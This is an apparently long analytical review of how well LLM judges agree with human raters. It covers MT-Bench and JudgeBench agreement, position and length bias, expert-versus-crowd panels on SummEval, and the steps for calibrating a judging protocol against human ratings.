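None of Norman's judges agreed with people more than 85.1% of the time on MT-Bench. GPT-4's rate in 2023 was 85%, but Zheng and colleagues excluded every comparison in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Norman's judges read each pair only once for this test, so their rates include such cases. They could therefore be modestly better than GPT-4 despite the nearly equal percentages.

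Comparing models within Norman's study avoids that problem. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa rose by 0.30 on JudgeBench, 0.13 on RewardBench and less than 0.01 on MT-Bench. Part of the gain on JudgeBench may be due to GPT-4o having to judge wrong answers it had written itself. But Mixtral and Llama, which had not written those answers, scored even lower.

A judge's rank on one benchmark also only weakly predicts its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Across all 21 judges, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.50. Chance could account for much of the MT-Bench order, because neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average. With 2,391 comparisons, an agreement rate near 85% has a standard error of at least 0.7 percentage points.

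Norman's team turned off or restricted step-by-step reasoning in the models that normally use it, to test all the judges under similar conditions. The newest models may therefore do better in ordinary use. This matters most for JudgeBench, where reasoning should help a judge find the wrong answer. These results don't show whether reasoning would also make a judge agree more with the MT-Bench voters.

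### How much of the gap is due to chance

Norman and colleagues conclude that agreement rates overstate what the judges can do by 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench. They get this figure by subtracting each judge's kappa from its agreement rate and attribute the difference to chance agreement, but chance explains less than half of it.

With two equally common labels, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so an agreement rate of 0.85 gives a kappa of 0.70. The published kappas are about 0.2 lower. For the same agreement rate to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 0.71. The people and the judge would both have to pick the answer in one particular position, such as the first, about 83% of the time, and nothing suggests that the MT-Bench votes are so lopsided.

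The missing points almost certainly come from ties, which the agreement rate leaves out. Norman's team don't say outright that kappa counts ties. But when they explain the kappa for MT-Bench, they describe the benchmark as having three evenly used labels (first answer, second answer, tie), and GPT-4's 66% agreement with ties counted gives almost the same kappa. Their explanation applies the chance rate for three labels to an agreement rate that leaves ties out, which would turn 0.85 agreement into a kappa of 0.78.

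On this reading, the gap divides as follows.

| Judge | Agreement rate | Kappa expected from two equal labels | Published kappa | Points due to chance | Points due to ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.698 | 0.511 | 15.1 | 18.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.484 | 14.9 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.576 | 0.376 | 21.2 | 20.0 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.830 | 0.661 | 0.444 | 16.9 | 21.7 |

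The simple formula works well on RewardBench, which has no ties in its human labels. It gives a kappa of 0.880 for GPT-5.4's agreement rate of 0.940, and the published figure is 0.879.

JudgeBench has no human ties either, but its figures are harder to explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher agreement rate than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). Two judges that are right more than 95% of the time must use the labels in nearly the same proportions as the answer key. Their chance agreement should therefore be almost identical, and the judge with the higher agreement rate should also have the higher kappa. Most likely, the agreement rate leaves out pairs the judge called a tie, while kappa counts them as errors. If so, the published agreement rates make judges that avoid difficult choices look better than they are.

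The warning that 85% agreement sounds better than it is remains valid. But for a developer who only needs to know which of two answers people prefer, the relevant kappa is about 0.70.

### Position and length bias in newer judges

Judges from the same period differ widely in how much answer order affects them. The first-answer gap below is the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half, which Norman and colleagues use to measure position bias. Repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs of the same judge.

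| Judge | Repeatability | First-answer gap | Verdicts changed by a swap, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

The published gaps may be twice as large as they should be. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in both orders on a share f of the pairs and is consistent on the rest. The first answer then wins f + (1 − f)/2 of the time, which is f/2 above one half. Qwen's gap of 0.192 would therefore require at least 38% of its verdicts to change when the answers are swapped, but only 18.9% did. Several judges' gaps are close to their rates of changed verdicts, as they would be if the gap were the first answer's share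 of wins minus the second's, rather than minus one half. Such an error would not change the order of the judges.

Newer models are not always less biased: the gap rises from 0.045 for GPT-4o to 0.053 for GPT-4.1 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. Before testing the newest models, Norman's team predicted that three reasoning models would all stay below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, though the test restricted the reasoning that might have helped. A judge that can work out which answer is right has less reason to be swayed by the order. The two best judges on JudgeBench, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed fewer verdicts on its hard pairs than on MT-Bench, while most of the others changed more.

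Qwen can be both the most repeatable and the most biased judge in the table because its verdicts vary very little at random at the settings Norman's team used. If it picks one of two similar answers because that answer comes first, it picks the same answer again when the comparison is rerun in the same order.

Norman's team contrast their judges' near-zero length correlations, all below 0.011, with the much larger effects in studies from around 2023. But the study's two oldest judges also had correlations below 0.01, so its own figures show no decline over time.

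These correlations are suspiciously small. Even if length had no effect, chance would typically produce a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 in a sample of this size, and none of the 21 values is clearly above 0.01. The judges saw each pair in both orders, which could have cancelled a real effect. If the program swapped the answers but not their recorded lengths, a judge that always chose the longer answer would seem to favour length in one order and brevity in the other.

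### Choosing between research proposals

The MT-Bench answers come from 2023 chatbots. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a harder test of preference. It tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

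Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, each in response to a research question. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, agreement between researchers was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after the discussion.

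To estimate human performance, they used scores from the two other researchers who had rated each proposal but had not discussed it with the first researcher. They drew one of these scores at random for each proposal and checked whether the higher score went to the proposal the first researcher had rated higher. It did in 77% of cases, excluding ties. A stricter version, which uses only pairs where one other researcher had rated both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs.

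Most of the models may have been guessing. Their scores range from 41% to 60% and average 52%. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, at least one would reach 60% about half the time. Fable 5 probably has some real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, but no other model improved with more reasoning in both formats tested. Newer models had no clear advantage. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest, scored 56%, and Claude Opus 5, the newest, scored 51%.

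The human figure is also uncertain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so one unusual opinion about any of them affects many results. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, the human estimate falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also favours people in one respect. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong commented that the researchers could revise their scores after a discussion and the models could not. One of the study's authors accepted that a fairer conclusion would compare the models with pairs of researchers who had talked. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side had enough time to form a considered opinion.

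Some of the models' errors were systematic. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same research question. The instructions told judges, including the models, not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but Baig and colleagues found that 42% of the models' explanations for these pairs did so. Fable 5 judged 31% of these pairs correctly when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. Across five leading models, hiding the question raised the score on these pairs by an average of 17 points, though 18 pairs is a small sample.

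Other disagreements look more like a difference in values. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' answers about importance correlated strongly with their own choices (0.56 to 0.83) and weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their answers about novelty correlated with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own. The models could often tell which proposal was more novel, a quality reflected in the researchers' choices, but gave novelty little weight in their own.

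*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored research skill by outcomes and found a different result. Models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, and a fixed coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. This doesn't conflict with the *TASTE* result, because designing experiments is a different task from judging proposals and the *TASTE* paper didn't test Opus 5.5. The contrast resembles the one between JudgeBench, where models quickly got better at identifying correct answers, and MT-Bench, where they got only a little better at matching human preferences.

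### Why agreement on MT-Bench has stopped rising

Noisy votes could explain the whole plateau. On the opening questions, two people who both chose a winner agreed 81% of the time, which limits how often even a perfect judge can agree with a voter. If a share p of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random voter with probability p.

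If p is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 81% between people means that p is 0.89, so the perfect judge would score 89%. At the other extreme, if people were unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two people would still agree 81% of the time (0.62 + 0.38/2 = 0.81), but the perfect judge would also score only 81%. Real pairs fall between these extremes, so the best judges, at 85%, can gain at most about four more points. The limit may be slightly higher in Norman's study. Zheng's voters cast about 3,300 votes, but Norman's team used 2,391 comparisons, and if the team merged several votes into one verdict, its labels would be less noisy than single votes.

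The choice of chatbots in MT-Bench makes progress even harder to see. Many of the pairings are lopsided, and almost any judge gets those right, so a better judge can gain only on the close ones. MT-Bench has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen the votes in training, which would tend to raise their scores.

Label noise is a less convincing explanation for the models' scores on *TASTE*. If unreliable labels were lowering those scores, the models should do much better on pairs where other researchers confirmed the label. Fable 5 scored 64% on the 63 confirmed pairs and 56% on the 16 pairs where most of the other scores contradicted the label. Kimi K3, the second-best model, scored 57% and 56%. These samples are too small to rule out a larger effect, but both models were far from reliable even on the confirmed pairs.

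Differences in taste can also lower agreement, and a more capable model won't necessarily remove them. Han and Kim's results on Arena votes fit this explanation, since Claude Haiku 4.5 matched voters better than the newer and larger Claude Opus 5.5. A model may find a flaw that voters missed, or favor cautious answers where voters prefer confident ones, and then its verdicts will differ from theirs more consistently as it improves. Such a judge may be more useful than one that copies the votes when a question has a correct answer, but on questions of style it fails to measure what people like.

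LLM judges still fall short in some cases that neither noise nor differences in taste explain well. On the Egyptian Arabic translations at WMT25, LLM judges ignored an instruction that human raters followed almost perfectly, though those judges were not the strongest models available. When the human judgments come from careful experts, a stronger judge can still agree with them much more often. On the translations that Popov and colleagues had three linguists mark, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the better translation 7.7 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4 did with the same prompt. On MT-Bench, the same two models are only 1.3 points apart.

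## Whether agreement depends on which people are asked

In November 2026, Narayanan compared one LLM judge's scores with ratings from SummEval's two panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers. The scores correlated moderately with the experts' ratings but hardly at all with the crowdworkers', so whether the judge appeared useful could depend on the panel.

### One judge and two panels

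Both panels received the same instructions. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and its ratings were weighted by probability as in G-Eval. The table shows Pearson correlations.

| Comparison | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts' average | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Judge and crowdworkers' average | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
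| Experts' average and crowdworkers' average | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

One crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at about 0.62, so the crowdworkers were not clicking at random. On relevance, the correlation between one rater and the rest of the panel was slightly higher for crowdworkers than for experts (0.613 against 0.595).

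A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either. The experts' average predicted the crowd ratings no better than the judge did, so a judge that matched that average perfectly would also have failed to predict them. Narayanan tested six models from the same family, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. Their average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but their average correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

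SummEval reports that crowdworkers tended to give a summary similar scores on all four criteria, as if they were rating its overall quality. But the correlation between the crowd's overall scores and the experts' was only 0.068, lower than it should be if the crowdworkers were rating overall quality.

### What the ratings depended on

Narayanan then measured how much each panel's ratings depended on which system wrote the summary. When the 1,600 scores are grouped by system, larger differences between the 16 group averages mean that the system accounts for a larger share of the variation in scores. Grouping the scores by article instead, into 100 groups, gives the share that depends on the article. Even random scores produce small shares, because the group averages differ by chance.

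| Scores | Variation tied to the system | Variation tied to the article |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 32% to 45% | 13% to 18% |
| Experts | 18% to 34% | 5% to 23% |
| Crowdworkers | 0.6% to 1.2% | 11% to 16% |
| Random scores | 0.9% | 6.2% |

The crowd ratings separate the 16 systems no better than random scores would, so they are useless for choosing a summariser. Narayanan concludes that crowdworkers responded to something that all the summaries of an article shared.

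The reliability of the crowdworkers' average ratings is about 0.83, so about 83% of the variation in those ratings is shared among crowdworkers. The article and the system together account for only about 15% of the variation. The remaining shared variation, roughly two-thirds of the total, must come from something about individual summaries that crowdworkers consistently noticed and experts did not.

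A data error would produce the same pattern. If the released file had attached each set of crowd ratings to the wrong summary of the right article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another, and their ratings would still vary by article but not by the system that wrote the summary. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published figures for agreement within each panel, but those figures would be the same even if the ratings were attached to the wrong summaries. There is no direct evidence of such an error. SummEval's creators also found almost no correlation between the panels, though presumably in the same data.

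### How far the result extends

The panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, since only the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's scores. In the first round, the experts agreed less than the crowdworkers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.49), but their alpha rose to 0.71 in the second. Narayanan claims only that one panel can't substitute for the other, not that either was right.

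The study also covers only one data set, one family of models and one prompt template. Narayanan examined 13 collections of human ratings in search of other data to test, but only SummEval had separate ratings of the same texts from two identifiable groups, along with the other information the analysis needed. Most collections don't separate their raters by group or use only one group, so nobody can tell how often such a split occurs.

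Other evidence suggests smaller differences. On diet advice, Szymanski and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with lay people differed from its agreement with dietitians by 16 percentage points. Narayanan also cites a 2021 translation study in which professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently, and some automatic measures tracked the professionals better.

### How disagreement within a panel limits correlation

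The human ceiling, √R, depends on how many people rated each text. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives a form of it that shows the effect of adding raters:

ceiling = √[Q / (Q + N/k)]

Suppose the variance of true quality across texts is 0.5 and the variance of one rater's error is 1. The highest correlation a judge can reach with the average rating is then 0.58 with one rater per text, 0.77 with three and 0.94 with sixteen. A judge with a correlation of 0.55 is close to the limit if one person rated each text, but far below it if sixteen did.

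Researchers can't observe Q directly, so *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates it from the ratings. The method starts with the variance of the texts' average ratings and subtracts the part due to disagreement. To calculate that part, it divides the variance of ratings within each text by that text's number of raters, then averages the results over all texts. This works even when some texts have more raters or provoke more disagreement than others. Cumlin recommends at least 50 texts with three ratings each.

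The estimate of the ceiling can be tested, because its square should equal the correlation between two similar panels rating the same items. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters of existing data sets into two halves. For one set of speech recordings, the predicted and observed correlations were both 0.80. For another, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the observed correlation was 0.30.

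"True quality" in this formula means the average rating that many more people of the same kind would give, so the ceiling can't show whether those were the right people to ask. For coherence in SummEval, the ceiling is 0.89 for the experts and 0.91 for the crowdworkers. Dividing the judge's correlations by these ceilings gives 0.64 for the experts and 0.03 for the crowdworkers, so correcting for noise doesn't narrow the gap between the panels.

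### Comparing a judge with an average

An LLM judge can agree with a panel's average more closely than the panel's members agree with one another, without being a better rater than any of them. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated ten pieces of AI-written business advice on four criteria. Claude's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average, while the correlation between pairs of managers averaged 0.158.

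The authors conclude that Claude tracks the group's opinion more consistently than any single expert tracks another. Their own figures don't quite support this, since the correlations between managers went as high as 0.88. The larger problem is that 0.715 measures agreement with the average of 16 people, which is easier to predict than one person's ratings, while 0.158 measures agreement with one person.

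To see how much easier, imagine adding a seventeenth manager who is no better than the rest. If R₁ is the reliability of one rater and R₁₆ that of the average of 16, the newcomer's expected correlation with the average is

√(R₁ × R₁₆)

With R₁ = 0.158, the formula for larger panels gives R₁₆ = 0.75, and the newcomer's correlation is √(0.158 × 0.75), or about 0.34. An ordinary manager would therefore score more than twice the 0.158 benchmark.

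Claude's 0.715 is still about twice the newcomer's 0.34, so it may have tracked the managers' shared opinion better than a typical manager would. But the calculation is approximate and covers only ten pieces of advice. Claude was also about a point harsher than the managers (3.53 against 4.58), and only 57.5% of its scores were within a point of the managers' average. A judge that gave everything a 4 would probably be within a point of nearly every average, since it would be for any average from 3 to 5.

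In one case, He and colleagues found that a fairer comparison reversed an LLM judge's apparent lead over human raters. On the readability of code, Mistral Large agreed with the median of nine students at an alpha of 0.28, while the students agreed with one another at 0.23. But when He's team compared each student with the median of the other eight, the students' figure was 0.40. The difference between the judge's figure and this one wasn't statistically significant, so the result doesn't prove that the students were better.

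### Texts that divide the raters

An overall agreement figure also mixes texts that everyone rates alike with texts that divide people. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Beyond correlation*. In one test, five people and Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each pair of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers ran Claude 20 times on each pair and used its most common answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

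| Human labels | Share of items | Between people | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems to agree with people about as often as they agree with each other, but it agrees less often than they do on clear items and more often on disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern on SummEval and MT-Bench. They conclude that noisy human labels make judges falsely appear to come close to the human majority.

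On disputed items, even a coin toss can appear to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two people label texts "good" or "poor", and you keep only the texts on which they disagree. Their agreement with each other is zero, but a coin toss always matches one of them, so it agrees with each person about half the time.

Sorting items by human agreement also inflates the human score on clear items. People score 1.00 on these only because the researchers chose items on which they all agreed, and a sixth person would sometimes have dissented. He and colleagues tested this with messages in which programmers describe their changes. When the person being tested had no part in choosing the clear items, human agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.93 on one criterion and 0.76 on the other. GPT-4 was still significantly lower on both, which supports Elangovan's finding that judges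 fall behind on clear items, though the true gap is smaller than the comparison with 1.00 suggests.

To test a person in the LLM judge's place, He's team held out one of three people who had rated summaries of computer code and kept only the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The held-out person "beat" those two by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo "beat" them by only 0.26 and 0.30. GPT-4-turbo's lead on disputed summaries is therefore not evidence of superhuman judgment.

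He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. None consistently agreed with people more than the judges in the original studies did.

### More than one defensible rating

Some disagreement comes from questions that have several reasonable answers. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues argue that the usual way of collecting ratings hides this, because it makes people choose one answer even when they would accept another.

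Suppose ten people label a chatbot's reply as "rude" or "not rude", and six choose "rude". All ten might think the reply is borderline and accept either label, or all ten might be certain of their answer. The votes are the same in both cases, but if an LLM judge answers "not rude", nobody would think it wrong in the first case, while six people would in the second.

When a question has more than one reasonable rating, adding raters won't solve the problem if each gives only one answer. Researchers can instead ask people to mark every rating they consider reasonable, then check whether the judge's answer is among them. The choice of method affects which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues report that the judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for multiple reasonable ratings. The gap on another task presumably depends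 on how many of its questions are ambiguous.

### Predicting how opinions are spread

If people reasonably disagree, a judge could try to predict the whole spread of ratings instead of the average. A summary that every rater scores 3 has the same average as one that half score 1 and half score 5, but a publisher might treat the two very differently.

In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) compared the probability a judge gives each rating with the share of people who chose it. They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and about 0.83 when they don't overlap. The table gives averages over 14 sets of ratings for Qwen2.5-7B.

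| Method | Distance from human ratings |
|---|---|
| Judge without correction | 0.565 |
| NAPHA, better of two versions | 0.396 |
| Best remapping of the judge's probabilities | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |
| Retraining the judge | 0.338 |

The uncorrected judge reproduced the spread of human opinion poorly. The other methods all learn from individual human ratings. NAPHA, which Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues proposed in *Post-hoc alignment of LLM-judges to human judgment distribution* (2026), adjusts the judge's probabilities after it has scored a text. Lyu's method slightly adjusts the model's internal calculations for each text without changing the model itself. Retraining the judge to match the spread of ratings, as in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), worked slightly better but adjusted about 88 times as many numbers.

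Most of the improvement came from remapping the judge's probabilities. Remapping uses only the information about the text that those probabilities already reflect, so much of the original error probably came from how the judge used the rating scale. Lyu's method also raised the average Spearman correlation with people's mean ratings from 0.449 to 0.579, so learning about disagreement also helped the judge estimate the mean.

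No method could reach a distance of zero on these data, because a few ratings only roughly reflect the wider spread of opinion. For example, if opinion on a text is evenly split between two ratings, three raters cannot reproduce that split, so a judge that predicted it perfectly would still have an average distance of about 0.21 from their ratings.

The corrections also depend on who supplied the ratings. Lyu and colleagues found that the corrections their method learned from one set of ratings transferred poorly to others. A judge's scores for the SummEval summaries would presumably need one correction to match the experts' ratings and a different one to match the crowdworkers'.

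Combining several judges may not recover the missing information. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tried to predict human ratings from the scores of a group of judges, but between 55% and nearly 100% of the variation in those ratings remained unexplained, depending on the criteria. Some of that variation is noise in the human ratings, which no judge could predict. But on one set of criteria, the judges were further from a standard set by two people than another person was.

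### The reply that people are inconsistent too

Researchers who favour LLM judges answer that human ratings are a flawed standard. Ozturk Birim and colleagues point out that raters get tired, settle for answers that seem good enough, and change their standards as they gain experience. On MT-Bench, when two people both chose a winner, they chose the same one only 81% of the time. On this view, it is unfair to expect an LLM judge to agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

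Several studies compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, had pairs of people decide whether each of 90 responses broke a particular rule. They agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, and the judge's kappa with them was within 0.05 of that. Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the average kappa between people, which was 0.801 in their study.

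These tests suggest only that if a judge agrees with a panel about as well as another person would, replacing one rater with the judge may do little harm on that task. With 90 responses, a kappa of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.07, which is too large to rule out a sizeable difference. Han's test is also easier to pass when human raters vary more, because the standard deviation is larger.

The legal benchmark *BenGER* tests more directly whether a judge can replace a human reviewer. It leaves out one reviewer at a time, compares both that reviewer and the judge with the remaining reviewers, and counts how often the judge is at least as close to them as the omitted reviewer is. This avoids comparing the judge with an average rating while comparing each reviewer with other individuals.

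Passing such a test wouldn't show that a judge can replace the whole panel. The 16 managers were individually inconsistent, but by the earlier calculation their average had a reliability of 0.75, because their separate errors partly cancelled out. Averaging 16 runs of one judge wouldn't have the same effect, because the judge's consistent preferences would remain in the average.

A developer also can't tell from inconsistent ratings whose opinion to use. The SummEval crowdworkers agreed with one another well enough to pass an ordinary reliability check, but their ratings did not distinguish good summarisers from bad ones. A judge trained to match those ratings might pass the same check and be just as unhelpful for choosing between systems.

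## Why and how a new judging protocol is calibrated against human ratings

A published agreement figure describes one combination of judge model, prompt, rating scale, task and human panel, and changing any of these can change the result. In Kocmi and Federmann's tests, GPT-3.5-turbo ranked between 62% and 89% of system pairs correctly, depending on the prompt template. Agreement also varies widely by task, and on SummEval it almost vanished when a different panel supplied the ratings. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines still treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply only rough fixes, such as averaging over several prompts. To calibrate a judge, people rate a sample of the same texts, and their ratings are used to decide how far to trust the judge and to correct its results.

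### Changing only the scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether the range of the rating scale affects agreement. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the scales differed only in their range.

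The table shows the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average LLM score. This correlation also falls when one group scores more harshly than the other.

| What raters judged | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
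| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chat answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale matches human ratings most closely overall. It had the highest agreement on four of the six benchmarks, but the 0–10 scale, which was the worst overall, did best on MT-Bench.

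That reversal could be due to chance. A correlation of 0.5 from 25 items has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.75, and the study's main tables don't include intervals. Comparisons between scales are more precise than this because the same raters scored the same items, but probably not precise enough to establish a difference of 0.05. The judge's randomness setting also affected its agreement with people. On the 0–100 scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement was 0.704 at one setting and 0.784 at another, a larger gap than that between the best and worst scales overall. Although the study is good evidence that scale can matter, it only weakly supports 0–5 as the right choice for a new task.

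The choice of judge affected agreement more, with values on the 0–5 scale ranging from 0.596 for Mistral-7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o. The overall figure of 0.853 overstates agreement on open-ended text, since agreement was below 0.6 for summaries and chat answers. Pooling different tasks probably raised the overall figure by widening the range of scores.

### Checking a judge against labels from other models

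Human ratings are expensive, so some developers use labels from another model as the standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested a judge of code quality on 54 cases. Human experts had scored 15 of them and a model had labelled the other 39, which the paper calls a real weakness.

A September 2026 study lets us compare the two kinds of label. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three LLMs translate passages from Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhism. Few people can check such translations, so Metzger wanted to find the ones most in need of human review. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a sample of 3,000 translations using a GEMBA prompt without a reference translation. A reviewer would start with the translations that had the lowest average scores.

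The same three models also labelled each translation in the sample as valid or as having a minor or major error, this time with a published English translation as a reference. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, independently labelled 500 of these translations. Reviewing the lowest-scoring 10% would catch 81.6% of the major errors according to the models' labels, but only 47.3% according to Metzger's.

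| | Models' labels | Metzger's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 3,000 | 500 |
| Major errors | 207 | 91 |
| Translations in the lowest-scoring 10% | 300 | 50 |
| Major errors among those | 169 | 43 |
| Share of major errors caught | 81.6% | 47.3% |
| Highest share that was possible | 100% | 54.9% |
| AUC | 0.970 | 0.924 |

Most of that drop comes from the different share of major errors in the two sets. A reviewer who reads 50 translations can't find more than 50 of the 91 major errors, so even a perfect judge would have caught only 54.9%. A reviewer who read 100 of the 500, slightly more than the number of major errors, would have caught 73.6%. On the larger set, the equivalent is reading about 227 translations, and interpolation suggests the reviewer would catch roughly 71%.

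The last row of the table, AUC, is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common major errors are. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen translation with a major error gets a worse score than a randomly chosen one without. The share of such pairs in the wrong order was 3.0% under the models' labels and 7.6% under Metzger's.

Using the same models to score and label passages may explain part of this rise, since a passage they misread both times would count as a success. But Metzger also filled the smaller set with difficult cases, including many where the scores and the models' labels seemed to conflict. AUC fell even more, from 0.885 to 0.789, for a weaker group of scorers that had supplied none of the labels. That suggests the difficult cases account for much of the change, so the study can't show how much the shared models inflated the judge's AUC. It also relies on one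 person's labels, which no second reader of Pali checked.

The models flagged errors in 287 of the 500 translations, but Metzger considered 102 of those translations valid. The models missed only five of the 190 errors that Metzger marked. Labels like these are useful for deciding what to review, but a developer who treated them all as correct would overestimate the number of errors.

### The steps of a calibration

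A calibration begins with a sample of texts like those the protocol will be used on, from the same systems, in the same languages and of similar length. A random sample gives the best estimate of overall agreement, but it may contain few close cases, where judges do worst. Developers can add more close cases if they report them separately or weight them by how common they are in use. In the Pali study, the models labeled 18.1% of translations in a deliberately difficult sample as having an error. When Metzger weighted each group by its true size, the estimate for the whole collection was 12.2%.

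At least two people should rate every text, using the same criteria and scale as the judge. With only one rating per text, nobody can tell the judge's mistakes from the rater's. The raters shouldn't see each other's ratings, the judge's score or the name of the system that wrote the text. They should also come from the group whose opinion the score is meant to represent, which for medical advice may mean doctors, patients or both.

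The next step is to measure how well people agree with one another and how well the judge agrees with people, using the same statistic and the same kind of comparison. If three people rated each text, researchers can compare each person with the other two, then compare the judge with those same two. Every agreement figure should have a confidence interval. For an agreement rate of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 87% with 100 texts and about 76% to 84% with 400.

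For other statistics, researchers can use the bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples from the rated texts, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the statistic varies across them. When two systems have answered the same questions, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) advises sampling questions rather than individual answers, so that each pair of answers stays together.

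An average can hide errors that all go in one direction, so it helps to read the texts on which the judge and human raters disagree most. Developers can also compare the judge's errors across systems, languages and text lengths, and swap the order of answers in pairwise comparisons.

These checks often lead to changes in the prompt or scale. The developer should then freeze the whole protocol, including the exact model version, and test it on rated texts that weren't used in tuning. Otherwise the measured agreement will be too high. If ten prompts each agree with people 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the highest score among them on a sample of 100 texts will average about 86%. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because real prompts share many mistakes.

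A new judge model requires a new check against human ratings, even if the prompt stays the same. The developer can do this without collecting new ratings by running the judge on texts that people have already rated. Output from a new system does require new ratings, because people haven't rated it yet and the judge may be more or less accurate on it.

### The alternative annotator test

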